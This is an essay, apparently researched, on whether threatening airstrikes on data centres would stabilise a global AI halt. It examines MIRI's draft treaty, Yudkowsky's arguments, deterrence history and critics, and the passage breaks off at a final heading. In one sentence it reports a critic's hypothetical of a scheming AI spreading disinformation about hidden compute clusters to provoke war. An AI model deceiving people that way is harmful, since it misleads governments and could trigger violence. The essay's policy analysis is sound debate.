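# Whether credible threats of force would stabilize or destabilize a global AI halt

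## The proposal to back an AI halt with force, and the terms of the debate

A global AI halt, or moratorium, is a proposed international ban on training AI systems beyond a set level. Its supporters want the ban to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some supporters think governments would have to back the halt with a standing threat to destroy the data centres of anyone who breaks it, including states that never joined. Other people expect the threat itself to wreck the halt or start a war, and some of them also fear superintelligence.

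### What a halt would forbid

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The usual cap on training is a FLOP threshold, which limits how many arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a developer may use to train one model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would limit the computation used to train AI models. According to MIRI's *Summary*, no signatory could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it and accept on-site inspections, and further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ cap is less than a tenth of what went into OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and was the first model to need more than 10²⁵ FLOP.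 By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models of that size. Under the agreement, companies could not repeat training runs that they finished years ago.

MIRI would have inspectors monitor chips because software is hard to monitor. The owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. MIRI would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better algorithms let developers get the same results with less computing power and so stay under a fixed cap. The rules would not cover most home computers or narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

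### Why one holdout could be enough

Many bans still help when some places defy them. If one region closes its coal plants and another keeps them, the air still holds less carbon dioxide than it would have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a ban on superintelligence is different, because whoever builds it endangers people everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, he wrote, Iceland could still produce the machine that kills everyone. On his account, stopping 5% of AI research would delay extinction slightly and save nobody.

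His argument depends on the premise that anyone who builds superintelligence in the near future will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die. Many people reject this premise. Someone who puts the chance of that outcome at one in ten has less reason to fear a lone holdout, but still has reason to.

The number of holdouts able to build advanced AI also matters. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A halt that controlled those firms would probably leave most countries unable to defy it, at least until better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. Large states have the best chance of building advanced AI without those firms, and they are also the most dangerous to bomb.

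### The TIME article and its clarification

Yudkowsky brought the idea of enforcing an AI halt by airstrike to a wide public in March 2023. An open letter had just asked for a six-month pause in AI development, and he answered in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to track every GPU sold, because developers train large models on these chips. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a large GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should make it explicit that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

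Some reporters took this as a call for nuclear threats. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky had asked the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that would not stop their research. He later rejected that reading on Twitter, saying he meant that states should destroy the data centre even if its owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply. The nuclear risk in the TIME passage was that the other side would retaliate, and he wanted to keep the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

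In 2026 he repeated, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that a conventional missile would be enough. His example was North Korea, which he said had around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he wrote, diplomats should tell it that the United States and China were terrified, and that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but he would accept the risk.

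The clarification fits the article's wording, so Vice was wrong about the weapon. Its point about the target was stronger, because an airstrike by China on a data centre in San Antonio, or by the United States on one in China, would mean war between two nuclear powers whatever kind of bomb was used. In Yudkowsky's example, two great powers that agree with each other confront North Korea, a weak and isolated state. Even if he is right about that case, it does not show what to expect when the holdout is a great power.

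Yudkowsky conceded on Twitter that his plan departs from normal practice. Most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and he called it extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a state that has not signed. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Both camps borrow their terms from the study of war, where some ordinary words have narrow meanings.

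Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect that the act will fail or that its consequences will outweigh the gain. A bicycle lock deters thieves because they expect to fail, and a parking fine deters drivers because they expect to pay. The threat to bomb a data centre works mostly like the lock. A government that believes the threat has little reason to spend billions on a building that will be destroyed before the training run ends.

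A threat is credible when the target believes that the other side will carry it out if, and only if, the target crosses the stated line. During the Cold War the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that could not have stopped the Soviet army, but any attack would have killed American soldiers, which made it easier for Moscow to believe that Washington would fight. The "only if" matters as much as the "if", though it usually gets less attention, because a state that expects to be bombed whatever it does has nothing to gain by complying.

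Assurance is the target's confidence that others will leave it alone if it complies. Yudkowsky wants the threat behind a halt to resemble the one behind tax law, which is enforced by force, though people who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them. But a taxpayer can appeal to a court, and no comparable court could reliably stop a great power from bombing a country that had complied.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger that the attacker expects later, such as a rival's future weapon. In the early 1960s American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites before China tested its first bomb, but decided against it. An attack is preemptive when the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the standard example, although historians still argue about what Egypt intended.

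Yudkowsky wrote of "preemptively" destroying a data centre, but by these definitions the strike would be preventive, unless the finished AI system itself counts as an attack. The distinction matters in practice because the threat of a preventive attack can provoke a preemptive one. A government that expects its data centre to be bombed soon may attack the bombers' airfields first.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Missile submarines gave the United States and the Soviet Union much of this stability, because a surprise attack could not find and sink them all and so could not prevent retaliation. A large data centre does much less for stability, because it stays in one place, draws a great deal of power and cannot survive a missile. Its owner therefore has reason to worry that the other side will strike first.

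The last term is the commitment problem, the inability of a state to promise believably that it will not use power it gains later. A hostage who has seen the kidnapper's face will promise not to go to the police, but the kidnapper cannot safely believe it. A country close to superintelligence is in a similar position, because its rivals could not hold it to a promise of restraint once it had the system. The enforcers also have a commitment problem, because they cannot easily prove that they will never move the line or use what inspectors learn about a country's data centres to pick targets in an unrelated dispute.

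### Two probabilities

The dispute is over whether a standing threat of force would make the halt more or less likely to break down and, separately, whether it would make war more or less likely. A halt breaks down when somebody trains a forbidden system, or when so many capable states leave or stay out that the ban no longer binds the countries able to break it. War here means fighting between states that goes beyond a single strike on a single site.

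A threat of force can make a halt more stable and also make war more likely. In an invented example covering one decade, the threat lowers the chance that the halt breaks down from 40% to 15% and raises the chance of a major war from 2% to 6%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous a breakdown would be. If *p* is the chance that a breakdown ends in global catastrophe, the threat reduces the risk of catastrophe from a breakdown by 25*p* percentage points and increases the risk of war by 4 points. If the war is counted as exactly as bad as the catastrophe, the two changes balance at *p* = 4/25, or 16%. If it is counted as half as bad, they balance at 8%. Two people who agree about how states would behave could therefore still disagree about whether to make the threat, because they differ on *p* or on how bad the war would be.

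Nobody knows the four starting figures, and most of the argument is about them. A threat that everyone believes and nobody tests would lower both chances, while one that pushes programmes underground and then leads to air strikes on them would raise both. MIRI argue that the baseline for comparison, a halt that makes no mention of force, also carries some risk of war, because a state that comes to see a rival's superintelligence project as a mortal danger may attack it with or without a treaty.

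### Where politics stands in December 2026

No halt exists, and no government has agreed to one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates, but the one-sentence statement has no enforcement clause. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people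 AI can get*. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on advanced AI in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none is law. The United States and China agreed in September only to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Earlier that month, experts had warned that Presidents Trump and Xi were unlikely to agree even to a slowdown, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

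### The positions

Yudkowsky holds that a clear, universal threat of force, made public in advance, would keep states from testing the halt, and MIRI's draft agreement would let signatories strike as a last resort. Critics argue that the same threat would drive programmes into hiding, give frightened states a motive to strike first and keep others from signing. Others would maintain a halt through inspection, shared interest and economic pressure, without a standing threat of force. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, want rival powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any race to superintelligence, with or without a treaty.

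## The case that a clear threat of force keeps the halt stable

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says he wants the force behind an AI halt to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and he hopes that nobody would ever have to carry out the threat. He builds on his comparison with tax law, and grants that predictable rules can still be very unjust. A peasant who has to hand over two thirds of his harvest gets little in return, but he knows how to stay alive. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary people are right to see a large moral difference between that and banditry.

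Even a predictable rule can go unnoticed, like a speed limit on a sign behind a tree. So he thinks the states in the halt should announce the threat plainly, to each other and to every state outside it, by saying that they fear superintelligence more than they dislike using military force.

That fear would also help make the threat believable. A government enforcing the halt would be protecting its own people and not just a distant ally, so outsiders would have less reason to suspect a bluff. But this works only if leaders see the danger roughly as Yudkowsky does and other governments know that they do. If the United States had signed the halt mainly to slow China down, a third country could reasonably doubt that Americans would go to war to enforce it.

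Yudkowsky also wants the force to be "uniform and universal", which is one reason he rejects private violence against AI companies. If attackers drove out one executive, the company would hire another, and if they ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips. Only governments can apply a rule everywhere. He denies that this would take a worldwide tyranny, as some critics claim, and points to the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building the bomb, yet it spread slowly without such a dictatorship. The comparison supports his claim that a halt wouldn't require tyranny, but it gives less support to the idea that a halt would be reliable. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite the effort to stop them, and on his own account a halt could not survive even one such failure.

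### Warnings that failed

Yudkowsky argues that many wars began because one side failed to predict what would lead the other to use force. His examples are Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

He cites the view that in 1939 Hitler read Britain's warnings himself instead of having diplomats explain them, and mistook their polite phrasing for weakness. The British documents are hard to reconcile with this. *Developments Leading Immediately to the Outbreak of Hostilities*, a set of papers from the British government's War Blue Book, includes the letter that Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain sent to Hitler ten days before the invasion of Poland. Some people in Berlin believed that Germany's new pact with the Soviet Union had removed the risk of British intervention, and Chamberlain wrote that "no greater mistake could be made." He recalled the charge that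 a clearer British statement could have prevented the war of 1914, and said he was resolved that there would be no such misunderstanding this time.

The British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, delivered the letter by hand and told Hitler repeatedly that an attack on Poland would mean war. Hitler replied in writing that he had noted the commitment and that it would change nothing. He also told Henderson that he was fifty and would rather have the war now than at fifty-five or sixty. Britain had done nearly everything Yudkowsky recommends, making a plain, conditional threat in public and in private and having a professional diplomat explain it face to face.

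Hitler understood the threat but did not believe it. Wheatcroft, in *Eleven Days That Shook the World*, a review of Richard Overy's history of the crisis, writes that Britain and France made their position clear all summer, while Hitler expected them to give way at the last moment. He had reason to expect this, since they had abandoned Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. British government historians write in *What's the context? 31 March 1939* (2019) that Chamberlain had called the international outlook "serene" and was planning trade talks with Germany two weeks before he guaranteed Poland. One reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Hitler did take expert advice, from his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing. Polner, in *Review of Richard Overy’s 1939*, writes that the British and French in turn thought Hitler was bluffing.

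Some historians doubt that any warning could have worked for long. *Britain and France declare war* quotes the economic historian Adam Tooze, who thinks Hitler saw war as essential to the health of the German nation. A reviewer of Overy's book for Times Higher Education also rejects the idea that the war was a momentary miscalculation. One episode does favour Yudkowsky. On 25 August Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland, and Hitler called off an attack he had ordered for the next morning. But he learned the same day that Italy would not fight beside him, so it is hard to know how much the alliance mattered, and he invaded within a week anyway.

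Saddam Hussein's case fits better, at least at first. A week before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the American ambassador told him that Washington took no position on Arab border disputes like his. The United States had no treaty obliging it to defend Kuwait and had made no clear threat for Saddam to misread. People still argue about whether a blunt warning would have stopped him, but the silence cannot have helped. Later events fit much less well. In November 1990 the UN Security Council authorised force unless Iraq left Kuwait by 15 January, and the United States moved roughly half a million troops to the region. Saddam stayed in Kuwait despite a threat that could hardly have been plainer, and the coalition attacked.

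The two cases support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, which is that vagueness can invite a war, but clarity does not prevent one if the target doubts the threat or would rather fight than back down. A coalition that let its first two violators off with sanctions would be in Chamberlain's position when it threatened the third. But the coalition could destroy the violator's data centre, and with it what the violator had hoped to gain, whereas Britain could not keep the German army out of Poland and could only promise a long war afterwards.

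### Article XII, step by step

MIRI has written the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary. Article XII deals with force and calls the measures it permits Protective Actions.

Any member state may take them, alone or with others. The agreement's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, can recommend action, but members don't need its permission.

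The acting state needs "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. Few developers would admit to that aim, so under the agreement's definitions, signatories presume that anyone who trains an AI system beyond the agreed limits without authorisation is pursuing superintelligence. This presumption would cover a company that broke the 10²⁴ FLOP cap to build a better translation program, even in a country that never signed. A state that left the agreement would also remain a possible target.

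The acting state should use force only after trying measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may skip these in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". That exception could apply to many violations, because sanctions usually take years to work, while a developer with enough chips can finish a large training run in months. Also, the longer a coalition tries milder measures, the more reason a violator has to think that the coalition will never use force.

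If the milder measures fail, states may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it. Article XII does not rank these options. In a later post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes escalating steps, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and the attackers must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use the threat of superintelligence as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims.

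The attacking state must also publish a statement when it acts, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the attack's protective purpose, identify the activities and assets being attacked, set out the conditions for stopping, and commit the state to stopping once they are met. Because the statement comes with or after the attack, it gives the target no warning. Yudkowsky would have diplomats warn North Korea before anyone fired, but Article XII does not require the attacking state to name a site and a deadline in advance. The sanctions might serve as a warning if there is time to impose them.

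The attacks must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, or once the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips. The acting state may also end them if it decides for itself that the threat is over.

All parties promise in advance not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. After a Protective Action, the Executive Council reviews what happened. If the Council finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the attacker, demand that the attacker give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or even recommend Protective Actions against the attacker.

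### Why MIRI writes the threat down

Most arms-control treaties leave the threat of force implicit, and Scher and colleagues accept that theirs could too. They make it explicit because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows what would follow a violation. They also argue that putting the threat in writing lets the treaty limit how force is used, for example by forbidding states to use airstrikes as cover for regime change.

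A clear threat of force can also deter leaders who disagree about the danger. A president who expects superintelligence to kill everyone needs no threat to stay away from it. The threat is needed for a president who expects it to bring enormous wealth or victory over a rival. MIRI thinks that president is mistaken, but the coalition cannot count on changing his mind in time. The prospect of losing the data centre can deter him whatever he believes about superintelligence.

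The temptation would be large. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) contrasted AI with the chemicals that governments banned to protect the ozone layer. He put the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion when they were banned, and the value of Nvidia's shares at $4 trillion. The ratio means little, because the first figure is a year's sales and the second is the value of a company's shares, but he is right that governments would be giving up far more this time.

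The rules on chips are meant to make the threat easier to carry out. States would have to gather their larger clusters in declared facilities, which Scher and colleagues note are easier to watch and disable. A violator would then have more reason to expect failure. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies an assumption behind Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal, that outsiders can see dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. If they can't, being able to strike the declared sites may not be enough to stop a violator.

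The threat would also reassure countries that do not want to cheat, and this is the strongest part of the case for it. Suppose China learns of a forbidden project in a third country. If Chinese leaders think nobody can stop it, they may decide that their own restraint is pointless and start training too. MIRI recognises that states with their own hardware may leave the agreement and join the race if they are not sure that someone can stop a rogue project. On this argument, a credible threat would keep the halt stable even if it deterred few violators, as long as compliant states trusted that force would stop the rest.

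Since frightened states might attack a rival's project even without a treaty, MIRI presents the draft treaty's inspections, dispute procedures and orderly withdrawal process as alternatives to force. Sceptics could answer that publishing a list of permitted attacks makes those attacks easier to justify. The treaty could both reduce attacks made in panic and increase deliberate attacks that have a legal justification.

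### The halt as a wartime alliance

MIRI also describes the agreement in a way that relies less on deterrence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to the military alliances that rivals have formed against a common enemy. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia in 481 BC, and Spain and Venice against the Ottomans in 1571. Britain and France fought side by side in the Crimea 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended. Russia and Japan were on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. The other examples are the Allies of the Second World War; the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to resist Japan; and the United States and Iran, which both fought Islamic State in Iraq.

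Distrust between the United States and China need not rule out a halt, since Churchill loathed communism and still sided with Stalin against Nazi Germany. Governments that are frightened enough will evidently also spend a great deal. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40% of American output a year, and forgoing some economic growth from AI would cost far less.

The examples are weaker evidence about stability. The longest of the seven alliances lasted ten years by MIRI's own dates, and MIRI says a halt might have to last for decades. Some alliances weakened while the enemy was still fighting. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, and in January 1941 Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army while Japan occupied much of the country. Each alliance also faced an enemy with a visible army. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less clear threat and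 not an external one in the usual sense. The two states most able to build it would also lead the coalition, so the coalition would have to plan for bombing its own founders, which none of the historical alliances had to do.

The comparison is also in tension with the rest of MIRI's case. MIRI writes that coalitions exist to defeat threats and that deterrence cannot deal with superintelligence because too many powerful actors believe they can win the race. Yet in the commentary on Article XII, deterrence is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". These positions are compatible if the threat deters most governments and the coalition uses force on the few it does not deter. But then coalition members should expect to drop bombs occasionally, whereas Yudkowsky describes force that everybody avoids. Even a low chance of war in each crisis would add up over several decades.

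### How close a state's own judgment comes to law

A credible threat needs both halves of "if and only if", and Article XII falls short on each.

The article permits parties to act but does not require them to. MIRI confirms that signatories would have no duty to enforce the ban on states outside it, only to help with reasonable measures or stay out of the way. Every government able to destroy a data centre could therefore wait for another to take the risk, whereas police officers do not usually leave an arrest to a neighbouring force. A violator might well bet that every government would wait, particularly if the violator had nuclear weapons.

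The "only if" half is weaker. The attacking state decides whether the evidence is credible, whether there is time for sanctions and how much force is proportionate. The head of the agreement's technical body could also tighten the training limits or shrink the largest permitted unmonitored cluster immediately, for up to thirty days, if he thought waiting posed a security risk. There may be good technical reasons for this power, but it means that a laboratory following the rules one day could be breaking them the next without having changed its equipment.

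Yudkowsky says that people can avoid lawful violence partly because it comes from a short list of known sources. Under Article XII, every new signatory would join that list. Few of them could destroy a defended site, so the list of real threats would stay fairly short, but its members would have different intelligence services and different enemies. The comparison to domestic law is also not always reassuring. A reader in Russia commented under Yudkowsky's essay that governments like his write laws that everyone will break so they can punish anyone they choose. Officials who govern that way might easily see Article XII as the same kind of law.

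Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a state accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for other states to wait for a ruling before they attack. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The review after an attack is a weaker check than it looks, because the council needs consensus to act. If the United States or China bombed a harmless data centre, the council could not condemn the attack without the attacker's own vote. A smaller state that attacked would have no such protection, which gives other countries another reason to doubt that the rule applies equally to all.

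Even so, a court may be too high a standard. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, no treaty specified what evidence they needed, which aims were forbidden or when they had to stop. A state under Article XII would at least know the numerical limits and could hold its attackers to their published conditions.

The drafters could bring the use of force closer to a legal process. They could require the technical body to confirm a violation first, require the attacker to name the site and set a deadline, and take away the attacker's vote in the review. Each change would make it safer to comply. But the first two would also give a violator days or weeks to move its chips, bring in air defences or finish the training run, and Washington and Beijing would probably refuse the third.

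### What the promise not to retaliate is worth

The coalition could attack a non-signatory under Article XII, but the promise not to retaliate would not bind that state, because that state never made it.

A signatory would have promised not to retaliate, but it could easily find a way out. The promise covers only "measured" attacks that meet the article's requirements, and the target would be judging whether an attack qualified while under attack. A government that had done nothing wrong would say that the evidence was false, so the attack did not qualify. One that had been cheating would already have broken the agreement on a matter it cared about more, so it would have little to lose from another breach. If anything restrains the target, it is the expectation that hitting back would make things worse. The attacker's public statement could help restrain it, because a government that believes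 the bombing will stop once it gives up the chips has less reason to fight than one that fears an invasion.

The promise is likely to matter more to other states than to the target. Suppose the target has a defence pact with another signatory. That ally has agreed in public, before any crisis, that a measured attack on a forbidden project is not an act of aggression, and its leaders could cite this as a reason to stay out. A government planning to cheat would have to assume that its allies might not defend it. The promise would not oblige them to stay out, however, and an ally that doubted the evidence or had troops near the site might still fight.

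## The case that the threat makes the halt less stable

Soon after Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, a critic on a forum for effective altruists asked readers to imagine the same kind of threat coming from China. In this thought experiment, Xi Jinping announces that AI threatens everyone's survival and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will launch airstrikes on data centres in Silicon Valley.

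The critic put the chance that Washington would comply below 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums from China and others. They would probably speed up AI research, give less attention to safety and move data centres out of reach of missiles. When the six months ran out, China could back down, having made things worse, or risk a nuclear war.

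The example is unfair to Yudkowsky in one respect, because Xi offers nothing in return, whereas under a halt China would have stopped its own research too. The critic answered that a nuclear power that refuses to join, and turns down every other offer, is in the same position as the United States in the example, however many countries have signed. The critic also doubted that anyone would need the threat, because governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could spend trillions on safety research or cut off a holdout's supply of chips. But the critic granted that someone nearly certain that AI would kill everyone might reasonably accept the plan.

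Scholars of war have since worked out several of these arguments in more detail. Most had in mind a race between the United States and China without a treaty, and some were responding to MAIM, so their arguments need adjusting before they apply to a halt.

### Hiding and hardening

A government that expects an attack on its data centres can try to make the attack fail. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, lists four ways in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025): shooting down incoming missiles, concealing sites, hardening them, or spreading the work out so that no single loss stops it. Mueller counts such measures as a kind of deterrence, since a rival that expects to fail may not attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the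 United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure to make the race calmer.

Under a halt, the same measures would do the opposite. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare their larger clusters and forbid them to hide anything from one another's satellites. A country that complied would therefore give the location of nearly all its advanced chips to the governments most able to bomb them. If it didn't quite trust those governments, it might declare 95% of its chips and keep the rest in a tunnel as insurance, with no plan to train anything. Inspectors who found the tunnel could not easily tell it from the start of a secret project.

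The best reply, from Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that AI hardware is now highly centralised and fairly easy to sabotage, and that moving it underground would take a lot of time and money. Delaney argues that rivals could use the delay to catch up, but under a halt it would also give other countries time to notice the move. And a government that means to cheat will hide its project even if the worst it faces is sanctions, so the threat of force causes only some of the hiding. The threat does give cheaters a reason to build under rock, which doesn't protect against sanctions, and it gives honest states a reason to keep some things hidden.

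### Finishing early or striking first

A threatened state may also try to finish building superintelligence before it is attacked. Mazarr argues that whichever side reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can then block the strike, so a threat of sabotage gives the leading side a reason to hurry. He and two RAND colleagues earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia because nobody can tell when the danger has arrived.

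In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how a government that fears a rival's AI threatens its survival may attack first or cut corners on its own AI to keep pace. They ask whether the United States could prevent this by promising restraint, and give two reasons rivals might not believe the promise. Penalties for breaking it that seem large today may seem trivial to a country that has become far more powerful, and the country's leaders or their aims may change. The second problem would also weaken any promise by the enforcers of a halt to leave compliant countries alone. A halt that lasted for decades would span many American presidencies, and one president's promise is weak evidence of what the next will do.

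A halt would remove some of the ambiguity that worries Mazarr, because the line would be a numerical limit. It would also keep everyone some distance from the finish line, though how far depends on breakout time. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that leaving AI chips in existence makes breakout too quick. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states scrapped both the chips and the factories that make them. They would still keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and political will to stop a breakout. With the chips still in place, a government that expelled inspectors from its own data centre would have every reason to run them at full capacity until the data centre was bombed.

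Few countries could gain anything by striking first at the halt's enforcers, the United States and China, so the danger of a first strike lies mostly between those two. Desperate leaders do sometimes start wars they are likely to lose, and Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example. But Japan's leaders were reacting in large part to an American oil embargo. If that case counts against a threat of bombing, it also counts against severe economic sanctions, which many critics of the threat would prefer.

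### Enforcement as a pretext

A right to attack violators could become an excuse to attack rivals. Scher and colleagues forbid this in the text, but the history of Cyprus gives some reason to doubt that such a clause would hold. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty guaranteeing its constitutional order. Each reserved the right to act alone if the three could not agree, but only to restore that order. In 1974 officers backed by the Greek junta overthrew the Cypriot president, and Turkey invaded, citing the treaty. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkish troops went on to occupy more than a third of the island and remain there today.

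The limit on aims helped other governments judge what Turkey did, but it didn't make Turkey leave. When the Turkish-held north declared independence in 1983, the UN Security Council cited the same treaty in rejecting the declaration, and only Turkey has recognised the new state.

The temptation to use force could be strongest for the country in the lead on AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider war over human-level AI unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from getting one. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would let people keep using existing models but forbid anyone to train new ones as large, so American and Chinese companies would keep systems that other countries could not lawfully build. If one of those countries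 tried to build its own equivalent of GPT-4, the United States could bomb the project both to enforce the halt and to protect its lead. Nobody outside the White House could be sure which reason had mattered more.

The evidence could also be false. The 2023 critic suggested that a scheming AI might start a disinformation campaign to convince the world that Russia had hidden clusters, similar to the false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 war. A human government could do the same.

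MIRI argues that rules make abuse easier to spot, since the attacker has to state its purpose and face a review. A state looking for an excuse to bomb a rival can also usually find one without a treaty. But the review has since lost a step. *Article XII*, an earlier version on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required the Executive Council to report its findings to a conference of all the members, and the November 2025 text omits this. Restoring the requirement would be an easy way to make abuse more embarrassing.

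### Refusing to sign

Governments are reluctant to sign treaties that let other countries bomb them. One commenter in the 2023 debate called the idea unprecedented and incendiary. The commenter noted that states never signed a treaty to bomb anyone with a suspicious reactor, even though many experts once expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they have. Approval would already be hard to get in Washington, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

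In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses overlap so closely that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. A cap on computing power partly avoids this problem, since it applies whatever the model is for. But inspectors would still need to monitor what the chips were doing, and a government has more reason to keep inspectors out if their own countries have reserved the right to attack it.

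Refusing to sign would not protect a country, however, because Article XII also covers countries outside the agreement. Members at least get a dispute procedure. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country through influence, offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions where those fail. They also propose introducing the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, so that states need not accept it all at once.

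The threat of force could well persuade smaller countries to join, though those that joined out of fear might leave as soon as they felt safe. It would not help get the United States and China to sign first, because no bigger coalition exists to pressure them. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, but leaders frightened enough to agree to a halt might also object less to Article XII.

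This objection is partly about writing the threat into the treaty. A treaty that didn't mention force would be easier to sign, and its members would be just as able to bomb a violator.

### A threat that nobody believes

Threatening force and not following through could do more damage to a halt than never threatening it. If a halt relies only on sanctions and one member breaks it, the others will be alarmed, but they already knew that sanctions might fail. If they had stayed in because they trusted the coalition to bomb any violator, and it then did nothing, they would lose their main reason to comply.

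Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could make such a threat believable to the other. He writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify a war. Mueller finds drawbacks even in a clear red line, because an opponent learns from it how far it can safely go, and because leaders dislike commitments that leave them no flexibility. American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

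Delaney adds that a state could expand its computing capacity and its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. He also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so Americans might take a real one for a bluff. A fixed FLOP threshold makes gradual expansion harder, because any run over the limit is a clear violation, but a country could still keep improving its models with many runs just below the limit.

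Delaney would address the problem of bluffing by escalating in steps. A cyberattack or minor sabotage would show that the attacker was serious and leave time to negotiate. Mueller observes that some threats are credible without such steps because carrying them out would plainly be in the attacker's interest, as it would be for a government that truly feared superintelligence. Credibility also depends on the number of targets. Mazarr's hundreds of targets make up the AI industry of a great power, whereas a small country with smuggled chips might have only one building. A coalition could credibly threaten that country but not China or the United States.

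### What the UN Charter allows

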